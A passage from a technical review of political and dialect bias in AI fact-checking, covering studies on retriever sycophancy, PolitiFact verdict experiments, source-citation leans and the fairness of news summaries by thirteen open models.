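Bakke and Heggelund deliberately slanted HerO's search text. Evidence can also be slanted without any instruction to do so, because a retriever's results depend on a query's wording as well as its subject. Even an unbiased verdict model may then receive a one-sided set of pages.

### How wording moves a query

To turn a text into a list of numbers, or vector, a dense retriever starts with a separate vector for every word or word fragment, adjusts these for context, and condenses them into one. Developers train it on queries and passages so that a query's vector lands near the passages that answer it. To rank passages, the retriever compares the query *q* with each passage *d* by cosine similarity:

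cos(*q*, *d*) = *q* · *d* / (|*q*| |*d*|)

The result is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

One vector has to represent the whole text, including its tone and emphasis. A simplified vector might have only two numbers, one for how much a text concerns the minimum wage and one for its emphasis, positive for job losses and negative for poverty. A neutral query at (1, 0) has a similarity of 0.96 with both an article at (1, 0.3) and one at (1, −0.3). A query at (1, 0.2) has a similarity of 0.996 with the first article and 0.88 with the second, so a slight change in the query's emphasis ranks the first article higher. The individual numbers in a real vector don't have such plain meanings, but similarity works the same way.

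Chen and Choi (2024), in *Open-World Evaluation for Retrieving Diverse Perspectives*, used one-sided statements as queries. Statements in favour of a position retrieved more documents supporting it than statements against it did, which they call "retriever sycophancy". *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025) reports that dense retrievers can also rank a passage that repeats the query's wording above one that contains the answer.

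### Queries about the same story

In *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries*, Tang, Deas and colleagues (2026) measured the effect with about 17,000 news articles from AllSides, which groups left, centre and right coverage of the same story. They kept equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning articles for each story, so an imbalance in the corpus couldn't explain a difference between queries.

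GPT-5-mini then read the centre article for each of 1,000 stories and listed its frames, meaning angles such as economics or fairness. For each frame, it wrote one query that a left-leaning reader might type and one for a right-leaning reader. This gave 3,723 pairs. The researchers hid the centre article from the search and measured the lean of the top *k* results:

lean(*q*) = (*R* − *L*) / *k*

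Here *R* and *L* are the numbers of right-leaning and left-leaning articles. Suppose a right-worded query returns five right-leaning articles, three left-leaning ones and two from the centre. Its lean is (5 − 3)/10 = 0.2. If the matching left-worded query returns four from each side and two from the centre, its lean is 0 and the gap between the two queries is 0.2.

Tang and colleagues also used real questions from two Reddit forums, 1,327 by liberals and 1,225 by conservatives. They used the title of each post as the query, and two language models had to agree on the author's politics after reading the body. The table gives the average gaps for five dense retrievers and one sparse retriever, BM25. Positive numbers mean that the retrievers returned more articles that shared the query's lean.

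| Retriever | News query pairs | Reddit questions |
|---|---|---|
| BGE-large | 0.027 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.023 | 0.069 |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 0.025 | 0.186 |
| Octen-Embedding-8B | 0.023 | 0.103 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 0.045 | 0.136 |
| BM25 | 0.043 | 0.195 |

Every gap is positive and statistically significant, although the gap for Qwen3 on Reddit is only barely significant. But the gaps for news queries are small. Replacing one left-leaning article with a right-leaning one changes the lean of ten results by 0.2, so these gaps amount to one replacement in every four to nine pairs.

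The Reddit gaps look larger because Tang and colleagues calculated them only from articles that two language models judged relevant. Most of the Reddit searches found no relevant articles, and the rest typically found two. Across all ten results, the gaps for the dense retrievers were 0.020 to 0.056, similar to those for the news queries, and BM25's was only 0.009. Liberals and conservatives also ask about different subjects on Reddit, which could explain some of the difference.

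### Health questions in African American Language

To test dialect, Tang and colleagues used 112,165 answers that doctors had given on a health website. For each question, the retriever had to find the doctor's original answer. Its score was 1 divided by that answer's rank, so first place earned 1 and second place 0.5. The researchers used a program to rewrite 4,999 questions from what they call White Mainstream English into African American Language (AAL), with three versions of each. They also compared 647 real questions that a classifier had identified as AAL with 659 in mainstream English.

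| Retriever | Loss with rewritten questions | Loss with real questions | Gain from translating real AAL questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-large | 0.050 | 0.034 | 0.032 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.023 | 0.077 | −0.005 |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 0.051 | 0.091 | 0.044 |
| Octen-Embedding-8B | 0.027 | 0.062 | −0.004 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 0.040 | 0.064 | 0.000 |
| BM25 | 0.024 | 0.040 | 0.023 |

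All six retrievers ranked the right answer lower for AAL questions, and only BGE's drop on the real questions could be due to chance. But the program that rewrote the questions in AAL made mistakes that no AAL speaker would make, such as "Shems" for "I'm" and "she" where the patient meant "I". Tang and colleagues acknowledge that these errors probably inflate the drop.

The real questions have a different problem, because the two groups of patients asked about different things. The words most typical of the AAL questions included "periods" and "baby", which reflect the subject, not the dialect. To test a remedy, the researchers had GPT-5-mini translate the AAL questions into mainstream English. This helped BGE, Nemotron and BM25 but made no detectable difference to the other three retrievers, whose losses had been 0.062 to 0.077. Unless the translations lost medical details, most of the loss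 for those three probably came from what the patients asked. Translation recovered about half of Nemotron's loss, so dialect does seem to matter for that retriever.

A fact-checker that works from a user's own words could have the same problem. If it ranks the supporting page too low to reach the verdict model, a true claim appears unsupported, and ClaimCheck's rules then allow the model to label it Refuted. Tang and colleagues tested questions to doctors, not claims, so the size of this effect in fact-checking is unknown.

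### Do shared words explain the gaps?

Left-worded and right-worded queries use different vocabulary, and a retriever could produce a gap just by matching words. To control for this, Tang and colleagues scored each word by how much more often one side's queries used it. They added up the scores in each query and fitted a line to the gaps, Δ:

Δ = *α* + *β*(lex<sub>R</sub> − lex<sub>L</sub>) + *ε*

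The lex terms are the totals for the right-worded and left-worded queries, *β* is the effect of the difference between them, and *ε* is the remaining variation. The intercept *α* estimates the gap that would remain if both queries had the same total. It was 0.018 to 0.031 for the dense retrievers, whose original gaps were 0.023 to 0.045. A similar calculation for the rewritten health questions barely changed the losses. The paper concludes that the retrievers respond to signals of identity beyond surface vocabulary.

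The BM25 result makes this hard to accept. BM25 compares only words, so words must explain its entire gap, yet the control reduced that gap only from 0.043 to 0.038. The control evidently misses most of the effect of word matching. One likely reason is that the score adds up partisan words without accounting for which articles contain them. Words could therefore also explain the gaps that remain for the dense retrievers.

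The full Reddit results are better evidence, because the dense retrievers had a gap there and BM25 had almost none. This suggests that a dense retriever can return articles that share the query's lean without exact word matches. But with the vocabulary control, BGE and Qwen3 had no detectable gap, while the other three dense retrievers kept 55% to 70% of theirs.

Tang and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the query vectors of the four open dense retrievers. The classifiers distinguished left-worded from right-worded queries with an F1 score of about 85%, and AAL from mainstream English with a score of 99%. At most layers, the query vectors held information about lean or dialect that the separate word vectors didn't. A retriever could therefore use this information when ranking, though these results don't show that it does.

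### When matching a viewpoint is a fault

Arguably, a retriever should return articles close to the query's viewpoint, because those are the relevant ones. One printed pair supports this argument. The left-worded query asks how a $10.10 minimum wage would reduce poverty, and the right-worded one asks about the jobs it would eliminate. An article about job losses answers the second query better. The two queries share a story and a frame but ask for different facts, so part of the measured gap is probably ordinary relevance.

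The argument fails when the same evidence would settle both versions of a query, as with "estate tax" and "death tax". If the two wordings return different pages, at least one search has probably missed something useful.

A fact-checker needs the page that best shows whether a claim is true, while other readers may want an article that shares their concerns. For a claim that a higher minimum wage would eliminate 500,000 jobs, that page is the original report, which gives the figure with its range of uncertainty. An opinion piece that repeats the claim in similar words could rank above that report.

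If this tendency is equally strong for left-worded and right-worded claims, both get more favourable evidence, and the checker may accept too many false claims from both sides. The tendency favours one party if it is stronger for one side, or if the model that plans the searches slants its queries towards one side. A left-leaning planner could bring up more left-leaning articles for every claim, whoever made it.

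### Offsetting a model's lean through the retriever

Tang and colleagues didn't pass their results to a verdict model, so their gaps show a tilt only in the evidence. How much a tilt affects the answer depends partly on how the model receives the documents. Xiao and Yu swapped the order of two search results, one that supported the right answer and one that supported a wrong answer. When agents had to choose which documents to open, putting the wrong result first made them adopt its answer more often. The increase was 7.6 to 66 percentage points in the nine models with a detectable effect. When the models received all the evidence, order had no detectable effect on nine of the ten. HerO gives its verdict model every passage it keeps, so which passages it keeps probably matters more than their order.

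Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, studied how the leans of the documents, the retriever and the answering model combine. They call it "bias conflict" when these leans pull in different directions. Their 200 political test questions each had a liberal and a conservative answer, taken from the matched statements that Fulay and colleagues had used. The retriever supplied one document, and the model chose an answer based on it. On their scale, −1 means always liberal and 1 always conservative. They model the result as

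*R* = *sE* + *L* + *ε*

where *R* is the lean of the final answers, *E* the lean of the retrieved documents, and *L* the model's lean without a document. The sensitivity *s* is the share of a change in *E* that reaches the answers, and *ε* covers everything else, such as how relevant the document is.

The ordinary retriever had a lean of −0.43. Kim and colleagues trained versions of it to return more conservative documents and found the lean at which each model's answers were balanced.

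| Model | Lean without a document | Lean with the ordinary retriever | Retriever lean that balances the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.85 | −0.50 | 0.40 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.89 | −0.50 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | −0.81 | −0.47 | 0.04 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.81 | −0.52 | 0.53 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.00 | −0.02 | −0.22 |

A biased retriever with only 109 million parameters could therefore offset the bias of a model with 405 billion. The smaller models needed a much more strongly biased retriever, apparently because their *s* is lower. For Llama 8B, changing the retriever's bias from −0.43 to 0.40 moved the bias of the answers from −0.50 to 0, so *s* is about 0.50/0.83, or 0.6. The same calculation gives about 0.9 for the 70B model and 1.0 for the 405B model. Kim and colleagues suggest that larger models follow instructions better, including the instruction to use the document. This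 also means that larger models pass on more of a retriever's bias.

By the same calculation, Llama 8B's answers would score about −0.24 with a retriever that has no lean, compared with −0.85 with no document. Most of the reduction therefore came from giving the model a document and telling it to rely on it, and the conservative tilt only had to offset the rest. But retrieval doesn't always reduce a lean. Gemma 2 9B went from −0.14 on its own to −0.25 with the ordinary retriever.

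If Llama 8B passed on 60% of a gap of 0.045 for news queries, the lean of its answers would differ by 0.027 between left-worded and right-worded queries. That is equivalent to between one and two answers in a hundred switching sides, since each switch changes the lean by 0.02. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the 60% comes from an experiment with different documents and a different number of results.

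Kim and colleagues tested gender bias in the same way, with questions such as who is a famous athlete. All the models tended to name men, and the Llama models needed a retriever that leaned towards women by 0.32 to 0.38. Size made little difference here, because even the smaller models readily named the person in the document.

Deliberately biasing the retriever toward conservative documents seems a poor way to correct bias in a fact-checker. The political questions were about opinions, so an even split was a reasonable target, but true and false claims may not divide evenly between the parties. The retriever would also favor conservative documents on every subject, while a model that leaned left on climate but right on taxes, as Fulay and colleagues' reward models did, would need opposite corrections on the two.

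The method also makes retrieval somewhat less accurate. On standard search tests, the ordinary retriever scored 0.526, the version that balanced Llama 405B scored 0.513, and the version that balanced Llama 8B scored 0.481. Small models, which need the strongest tilt, would therefore lose the most accuracy. No version of the retriever balanced Qwen 2 7B, because the model leaned strongly and barely responded to the documents. Builders would have to find the right setting for each model and could not assume it would suit another task.

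### Neutral and paired queries

Changing the queries is simpler than retraining the retriever. The model that plans the searches could replace loaded words with neutral ones, or write one query for each side. *Towards Robust Fact-Checking* (2025) describes a fact-checker that writes several queries for each part of a claim, using synonyms and different angles, partly to limit bias in the results.

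Tang and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to write a neutral query alongside each left-worded and right-worded pair, but they left the neutral queries out of their analysis. Comparing all three could show whether the neutral query's results fall midway between the other two or lean to one side.

Chen and Choi collected 3,208 contentious questions and checked whether the top five documents covered every perspective listed for each question. They then had GPT-4 write a query for each perspective it could identify, and merged the results. Coverage improved in six of eight combinations of retriever and document collection. With the dense retriever Contriever, the share of questions with every perspective covered rose from 30.6% to 33.7% on a large snapshot of the web, but fell from 26.4% to 24.8% on pages from Google. In the web snapshot, the top 100 documents from several retrievers together covered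 every perspective for 89% of questions, so the main problem was that the retrievers ranked the missing views too low.

Biswas and Uzuner also tried their two-sided search on LIAR, a collection of American political claims. With Google results, the second search changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +1.9 percentage points, depending on the model. They didn't compare claims from the left and right, and Chen and Choi measured coverage of perspectives, not party lean, so it is still untested whether paired queries make a fact-checker less partisan.

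A small model may also be bad at looking for evidence against its own guess. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) had models work out a hidden rule about three numbers by proposing examples. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B proposed an example that contradicted its current guess about once in eight tries, and it found the rule in 21% of games. When instructed to try opposites, it proposed contradicting examples about one time in four and found the rule in 36% of games. With reasoning off, the instruction left the success rate at 6%. Planning a search is a different task, but the result suggests a small model may need both an explicit instruction and its reasoning mode to do it well.

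Neutral wording doesn't guarantee neutral results either, because the search engine still chooses the pages. Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, sent neutral queries such as "European elections 2024" to four search engines before the 2024 European Parliament election. Among the political figures and parties named in headlines and web addresses, the radical right appeared most often, and more than polls, past election results or media coverage would predict. Before the American election, 83% of the issues in Google's results for queries about the most important issues mattered more to Republican voters. Excluding the economy, which matters to most voters, the share was 62%. Mentions don't necessarily show support, and many of these pages may have been critical.

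## PolitiFact claims checked with and without chosen evidence

Tang and colleagues measured what retrievers find, but not how it changes a verdict. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested how much verdicts on political claims improve with better evidence. They gave 15 models claims that PolitiFact had already rated, first without supplying evidence and then with summaries of PolitiFact's articles.

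The claims date from PolitiFact's launch in 2007 to October 2024, and the main comparison covers 6,137 of them. PolitiFact rates claims True, Mostly True, Half True, Mostly False, False or Pants on Fire (false and ridiculous). The prompt named whoever made the claim and let the models answer "Not enough information".

Standard models used only what they had learned in training, while others could write out their reasoning, search the web, or both. In the last condition, a retriever also searched a collection of 24,451 summaries and gave each model those closest to the claim. The table shows macro-F1 across the six ratings.

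| Model | Type | No summaries | Six summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Standard | 0.26 | 0.90 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Standard | 0.25 | 0.89 |
| o1 | Reasoning | 0.38 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 0.31 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o Search | Web search | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o mini Search | Web search | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Web search | 0.27 | 0.87 |

Without evidence, GPT-4o got 27% of the ratings right, while a program that always answered "False" would have got 31%. The six-point scale partly explains the low score, because rating a Pants on Fire claim False counts as a full mistake. The models are also old, from 2024 and early 2025.

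Reasoning brought small, inconsistent gains. Web search helped the GPT models a great deal, but Gemini 2.0 Flash scored slightly lower with it than without it (0.27 versus 0.32) and almost never cited a page.

### Summaries that contained the answer

Every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and for 98% of claims the article about that claim was among the six. A model therefore only had to recognise the right summary and copy its rating. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that these models are limited by access to the right information, not by their reasoning about it. They may be right, but this experiment can't show that because the summaries included the answer. A better test would remove the verdicts from the summaries and, in a separate run, withhold the matching article.

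GPT-4o Search could also often read PolitiFact's verdict, since it linked to the exact PolitiFact article for 46% of claims. ClaimCheck's experiments dropped pages published after the claim to prevent this. New claims have no fact-check to find, so the gains from web search would probably be smaller for them.

The summaries also can't correct any political slant in PolitiFact's ratings. PolitiFact supplied both the evidence and the reference labels, so a model that copied every rating would score perfectly even if the ratings were slanted.

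### The smallest models

Llama 3.2 3B gained much less from the summaries than the larger models in its family did.

| Model | No summaries | Three | Six | Nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.14 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.15 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 0.20 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

On its own, the 3B model seems to have defaulted to Mostly False. The published figures imply that it gave that rating to about 70% of all claims. It rated almost none of the 639 True claims True.

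With six summaries, the model's accuracy rose from 20% to 41%, but it still often gave the wrong rating even though the prompt nearly always contained the right one. The retriever ranked the matching summary first for at least half of the claims, so a program that copied the first rating it saw would have been more accurate. ClaimCheck's Qwen3-4B is newer and uses reasoning, so it may do much better, but DeVerna and colleagues didn't test it.

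### Which sources the models cited

The two GPT search models mostly cited fact-checking sites, followed by news outlets and government pages. They cited PolitiFact most often, and FactCheck.org, Snopes, Wikipedia, the Associated Press and CNN were also among the most cited sources.

DeVerna and colleagues took reliability scores from NewsGuard, whose journalists rate outlets from 0 to 100. For political orientation, they used a scale based on which registered voters shared a site's links on Twitter, from −1 (only Democrats) to 1 (only Republicans). The cited sources tended to be reliable and left-leaning, even when they excluded PolitiFact, which scores 100 for reliability and about −0.3 for orientation.

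That scale describes an outlet's audience, which is only a rough guide to its content. The label also depends on the cut-off. Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, counts outlets between −0.33 and 0.33 on a similar scale as centre, which would include PolitiFact. Yang examined about 33,000 news citations in answers to real users' questions, most of which weren't about politics.

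| Provider | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | High quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14.5% | 0.3% | 96.2% |
| Google | 26.3% | 0.8% | 92.2% |
| Perplexity | 23.6% | 1.2% | 89.7% |

Most of the remaining citations went to centre outlets, and right-leaning outlets were rare for every provider. This doesn't establish that the language models prefer the left, because the search engine may have ranked left-leaning pages higher. Yang cites earlier audits that found such a tendency in Google's results. To test whether the models themselves favour left-leaning pages, a researcher would need to compare the pages they cited with the full list that the search engine returned.

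### Reliability or political preference?

An impartial system that looked for reliable outlets could also cite more left-leaning ones. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, found that experts gave left-leaning American outlets higher ratings on average. To account for this, they subtracted the expert rating of each outlet from the model's rating. Relative to the experts, seven of nine models, including Llama 3.1 8B, rated left-leaning outlets more generously than right-leaning ones. The models were given only each outlet's web address, so their ratings depended on what they had learned in training.

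The subtraction doesn't fully remove the effect of reliability. Suppose experts rate left-leaning outlets 0.8 on average and right-leaning ones 0.4. A model that has no political preference but exaggerates differences in quality might rate them 0.9 and 0.3. The differences from the expert ratings, +0.1 and −0.1, would look like a liberal bias. Comparing left-leaning and right-leaning outlets that have the same expert rating would avoid this.

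Expert ratings may have their own slant, which is a reason to compare models with the public too. *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans* (Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt, 2026) compares models with both experts and the public on 27 American and 20 German outlets. The expert ratings came from the staff of Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates outlets, and the public ratings came from surveys. The table shows how closely the raters' credibility rankings of the American outlets agreed, from 1 for the same ranking to −1 for the reverse.

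| Rater | Experts | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.08 | −0.04 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.81 | 0.36 | −0.05 | −0.24 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.14 | −0.01 |
| Experts | – | 0.72 | 0.77 | −0.47 |

The models agreed closely with the experts, and more with Democrats than with Republicans. But the experts' ratings were also much closer to Democrats' than to Republicans', and this gap was about twice as large for the experts as for any of the models. As Wenzel Neves and colleagues suggest, the models' agreement with experts could therefore explain their apparent centre-left preference.

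The correlations with public opinion are also uncertain. The paper marks all three correlations with Democrats as significant, but with 27 outlets a correlation must reach about 0.47 to pass its threshold. On the political orientation of American outlets, the models' ratings agreed with those of every group, though slightly less with those of Republicans. For German outlets, the models' credibility ratings again agreed closely with the experts' (0.86 to 0.93), but no political camp's ratings were consistently the closest to the models'.

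Some of the agreement with experts may come from memorization. GPT-OSS mentioned Media Bias/Fact Check or AllSides, the source of one of the surveys, in 1.8% of its explanations, so it had evidently been trained on such ratings.

All three models are too large to count as small here, and Wenzel Neves and colleagues list smaller models among those still to be tested. The closest result for a small model is Yang and Menczer's for Llama 3.1 8B, which compares the model with experts but not with each party's voters. Yang and Menczer also found that smaller models made more factual errors about outlets, such as confusing one organisation with another, so a small model may misrate an obscure outlet for reasons unrelated to politics.

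### Hiding and swapping the outlet's name

Changing the outlet's name while keeping the article the same separates a preference for outlets from a judgement of content more directly. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, did this with 12 models, ten of which had 14 billion parameters or fewer. For each of 3,855 news events, a model chose one of three articles, which came from a left-leaning, a centre and a right-leaning outlet.

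Most models chose right-leaning articles less often when they could see the outlets' names. The models chose a right-leaning article more often when the researchers put a left-leaning or centre outlet's name on it, so the names influenced the choice independently of the content. The smallest models, such as Llama 3.2 1B, had only weak preferences between outlets. Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4, the two models that Fathom uses, had stronger preferences.

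These results matter for ClaimCheck because its model sees where each page comes from. Hiding the source would prevent the model from favouring familiar outlets, but it would also remove useful information about reliability. Telling the models not to favour any outlet did little and sometimes increased the preference for left-leaning and centre outlets. Yang and Menczer had more success when they told models to identify as political independents, with five of the nine showing no significant bias.

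Models also prefer some kinds of source to others. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models, from 3 to 72 billion parameters, pairs of conflicting facts from different sources. The sources were invented, so the politics of real outlets couldn't affect the result. The models generally favoured government agencies, then newspapers, over individuals and social media users. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations, which could put a true claim at a disadvantage if only a small local paper had reported it.

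Repeating the less trusted source's information could reverse the preference. This makes ClaimCheck's tendency to repeat earlier pages in its summaries more worrying, because it could give a weak source extra influence over the verdict.

### Results by the speaker's party

DeVerna and colleagues collected each speaker's name but don't break down their results by party. Someone could add each speaker's party and compare error rates. If a model wrongly refuted 10% of one party's true claims and 20% of the other's, it would take about 200 true claims from each party to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The 6,137 claims include 1,549 rated True or Mostly True, which is probably enough even without the anonymous social media posts.

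A few months of fact-checks would include too few claims to measure error rates well. The Daily Signal (2025), a conservative outlet, counted 68 PolitiFact ratings of Republicans and 23 of Democrats in the first five months of 2025. By its count, PolitiFact put 85% of the Republican claims and 39% of the Democratic claims on the false side of the scale. That leaves about 10 Republican and 14 Democratic claims rated Half True or better, and with only 10 claims, one mistake changes the error rate by ten points. The Daily Signal presents its count as evidence that PolitiFact is partisan, but the difference could also come from what the politicians said.

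If those ratings were correct, a checker that caught 90% of each party's false claims and wrongly refuted 10% of its other claims would be right in 98% of its refutations of Republicans but only 85% of its refutations of Democrats.

In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) analysed about 1.7 million fact-check requests that X users sent to Grok and Perplexity in 2025. They report that both systems rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts inaccurate more often, as professional fact-checkers and crowds had done in earlier work. That agreement makes it less likely that the models alone caused the difference, but data from deployed systems, like other totals, don't give the error rates for each party.

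Giving a model the same claim from different speakers could show whether a speaker's identity changes the verdict. AlDahoul and Zaki (2026), in *From Leniency to Suspicion*, gave models PolitiFact claims with invented posters who differed only in their jobs. Later training with a recipe called Tülu 3 made two open models more suspicious of people in lower-status jobs, but by less than one percentage point. Later training by Meta, Alibaba and Mistral had no such effect on their models. *Unequal Verdicts* (2026) reports that changing the gender of a speaker's job title also affected verdicts on PolitiFact claims.

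AlDahoul and Zaki cite earlier audits in which party labels changed models' judgements of identical text, but their experiment concerns jobs and uses open models with at least 24 billion parameters. A test for small fact-checkers could give a model the same claim and evidence with the speaker described as a Democrat, as a Republican, or not at all. The test would need invented speakers, because a model may have memorized who made a famous claim and how PolitiFact rated it.

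## Thirteen models summarising politically mixed news

After a fact-checker finds its pages, a model has to summarise them, and it can give one political side more space in the summary even if the pages come equally from both. Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026), in *When Bigger Isn't Better*, tested for this by giving 13 open models several news articles about the same event and asking for one summary. The models came from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families and had 1 to 72 billion parameters.

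The articles came from FairNews, a collection of 742 articles on 181 events that Huang and colleagues built from an archive of American news. A program grouped articles that appeared within three days of each other and used similar words, and the researchers merged overlapping groups. They labelled each article left, centre or right according to AllSides' rating of its publisher, and kept only events that all three kinds of outlet had covered. Because the labels describe publishers, a plain report in a right-leaning newspaper counts as right-leaning. The collection leans somewhat left because left-leaning outlets supplied more of the articles on the most heavily covered events.

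### Five measures of fairness

| Measure | What it counts | Fairer when |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral tone | Share of sentences with neither positive nor negative sentiment | Higher |
| Equality gap | Largest minus smallest share among left, centre and right sentences | Lower |
| Ratio distance | Difference between the left, centre and right shares in the summary and in the sources | Lower |
| Name coverage | Share of the people, places and organisations in the sources that the summary mentions | Higher |
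| Sentiment distance | Difference in tone towards the two most frequent names | Lower |

For the equality gap, a classifier labels every sentence left, centre or right. In one of the paper's examples, about Rudy Giuliani's talk of pardons during the Russia investigation, the sources were split equally among the three labels, but the summary was 15% left, 20% centre and 65% right. The gap is the largest share minus the smallest, 0.65 − 0.15 = 0.50, where 0 means equal shares and 1 means every sentence has the same label.

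Even an impartial summary will rarely score 0, because it has so few sentences. If a summary has 12 sentences and each is equally likely to get any of the three labels, chance alone produces an average gap of nearly 0.3.

The ratio distance measures how much of the summary would have to change sides to match the sources, and a move from right to left counts double. In the Giuliani example, about 18 percentage points would have to move from right to left and 13 from right to centre, so the distance is 2 × 0.183 + 0.133 = 0.50.

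### How the small models did

The table shows the smaller models, followed by a mid-sized model and the largest one from each family. The first three columns cover events with equal numbers of articles from each side, and the others cover all events.

| Model | Left | Centre | Right | Equality gap | Neutral tone | Name coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 41.4% | 21.1% | 37.5% | 0.538 | 41.0% | 6.9% |
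| Gemma 3 4B | 30.3% | 7.2% | 62.5% | 0.586 | 40.5% | 9.2% |
| Llama 3 1B | 30.7% | 19.9% | 49.5% | 0.569 | 41.6% | 6.9% |
| Llama 3 3B | 37.4% | 6.2% | 56.4% | 0.602 | 39.3% | 7.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 54.1% | 6.5% | 39.4% | 0.570 | 35.6% | 6.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 48.3% | 4.1% | 47.5% | 0.585 | 35.6% | 8.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.8% | 18.0% | 55.3% | 0.481 | 48.9% | 10.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 39.2% | 6.8% | 54.0% | 0.590 | 44.1% | 8.2% |
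| Qwen 2.5 7B | 44.0% | 8.2% | 47.8% | 0.553 | 41.1% | 9.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25.1% | 9.3% | 65.6% | 0.578 | 45.2% | 9.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 38.2% | 5.3% | 56.4% | 0.613 | 41.7% | 6.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 26.6% | 22.3% | 51.1% | 0.496 | 53.3% | 8.0% |

Centre material made up a third of the balanced input but only 4.1% to 22.3% of the summaries. Most models gave the largest share to the right, although the smallest Qwen models leaned left or split almost evenly between left and right.

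Gemma 3 1B's summaries seem to lean strongly in different directions on different events, and the leans largely cancel out in the average. Its typical summary had an equality gap of 0.538, but its average shares differ by only about 20 points, which makes it look the most balanced of the small models.

Huang and colleagues conclude that mid-sized models are generally the fairest. Their scores support this for two of the three families. Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3 8B were each the best in their family on four of the five measures. But Qwen 2.5 7B was clearly the best in its family on only one, and it had a larger equality gap and a less neutral tone than Qwen 2.5 72B. Models with up to four billion parameters had a less neutral tone and lower name coverage than the mid-sized model in their family. The smallest model in each family also scored lowest for factual consistency with the sources.

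### Labelling sentences left or right

The political results depend on the classifier, which was trained on labelled news articles, but Huang and colleagues mostly use it on single sentences. Many sentences in a news summary have no political lean, but the classifier still has to assign them a label. The paper gives an F1 score of about 83% for the tone classifier but no figure for the political one.

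All 13 models seemed to neglect the centre. They may share this tendency, or the classifier may rarely choose "centre" for text written like a summary, which would make every model seem to neglect it. Running the classifier on each sentence of the original centre articles would help to show which explanation is right. Huang and colleagues instead compare the summaries with the publishers' labels.

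Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 72B also had a suspicious combination of results, with the smallest equality gaps of all 13 models and the largest ratio distances. Huang and colleagues see a trade-off between equal and proportional coverage, but the two are the same for the 75 of 181 events that have exactly one article from each side. The classifier may explain part of the disagreement between the measures. To calculate the ratio distance, the researchers run it on the whole summary at once and treat its confidence in each label as that side's share of the text. But a classifier can be 90% confident that a summary is centrist without 90% of the content being centrist.

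Larger language models aren't reliable judges of political lean either. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mao and Cambria, 2025) tested four models on labelling news articles as left, centre or right. When GPT mislabelled election articles, it placed them too far right about three times in four, while Gemini placed the articles about race that it mislabelled too far left about four times in five. Errors in automatic labels can therefore make a summariser look biased in a direction that depends on the topic.

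### Prompts that ask for balance

Huang and colleagues tried four prompts meant to reduce bias and reported the fairness results for the mid-sized models. One prompt was an instruction to separate facts from opinions and balance the perspectives. Another described the model as an unbiased assistant. A structured prompt listed guidelines, such as identifying each side's view and pointing out when an article was one-sided. The fourth gave each publisher's name and political lean, and included an instruction to preserve each article's emphasis and tone instead of evening them out.

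The structured prompt gave the most consistent improvement, while the effects of the other prompts varied with the model and the measure. Tone and political balance changed most. Sentiment towards named people and organisations barely changed under any prompt, and name coverage fell slightly below the baseline in all three families.

Coverage probably fell because the summaries could be no longer than 512 tokens (word fragments). In the Giuliani example, the summary kept eight of the 74 names in the sources. A model that has to describe each side's view has less room for individuals, and may replace several names with "critics" or "supporters". This can make a news summary fairer, but it can also remove details that a fact-checker needs. For example, a balanced paragraph about what the two parties think of a contract won't show whether a particular official approved it. The five-sentence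 limit in ClaimCheck's summarisation prompt would leave even less room for both the parties' views and the names.

Huang and colleagues suspect that sentiment is hard to change by prompting because models represent it too deep in the network for an instruction to affect, but they didn't test this. The measure may also be part of the problem. In another summary of the Giuliani articles, the share of neutral sentences about him fell from 93% in the sources to 50%. The sources mostly quoted him, while the summary described him criticising a judge's decision and speaking out against the investigation. The measure counts this shift as a distortion, even though the summary may accurately report what he said.

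Telling the model about the publishers produced the most neutral tone, but also the largest drop in wording shared with the sources. For the Llama and Qwen models, the overlap score fell by 0.037 or 0.038 in almost every case, regardless of model size or article order. Separately generated summaries would normally vary more than this, so the figures need checking.

The researchers also had the largest model in each family compare the family's summaries in pairs and choose the fairest. This improved the equality gap for Llama and left Qwen largely unchanged. For Gemma, it improved the ratio distance but made most other scores worse. Huang and colleagues suggest that Gemma's 27-billion-parameter judge was too small to follow the instructions, but that wouldn't explain why Qwen's 72-billion-parameter judge made so little difference. A judge the size of Qwen's would also be impractical for a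 fact-checker meant to run on one graphics card.

### Condensing one article

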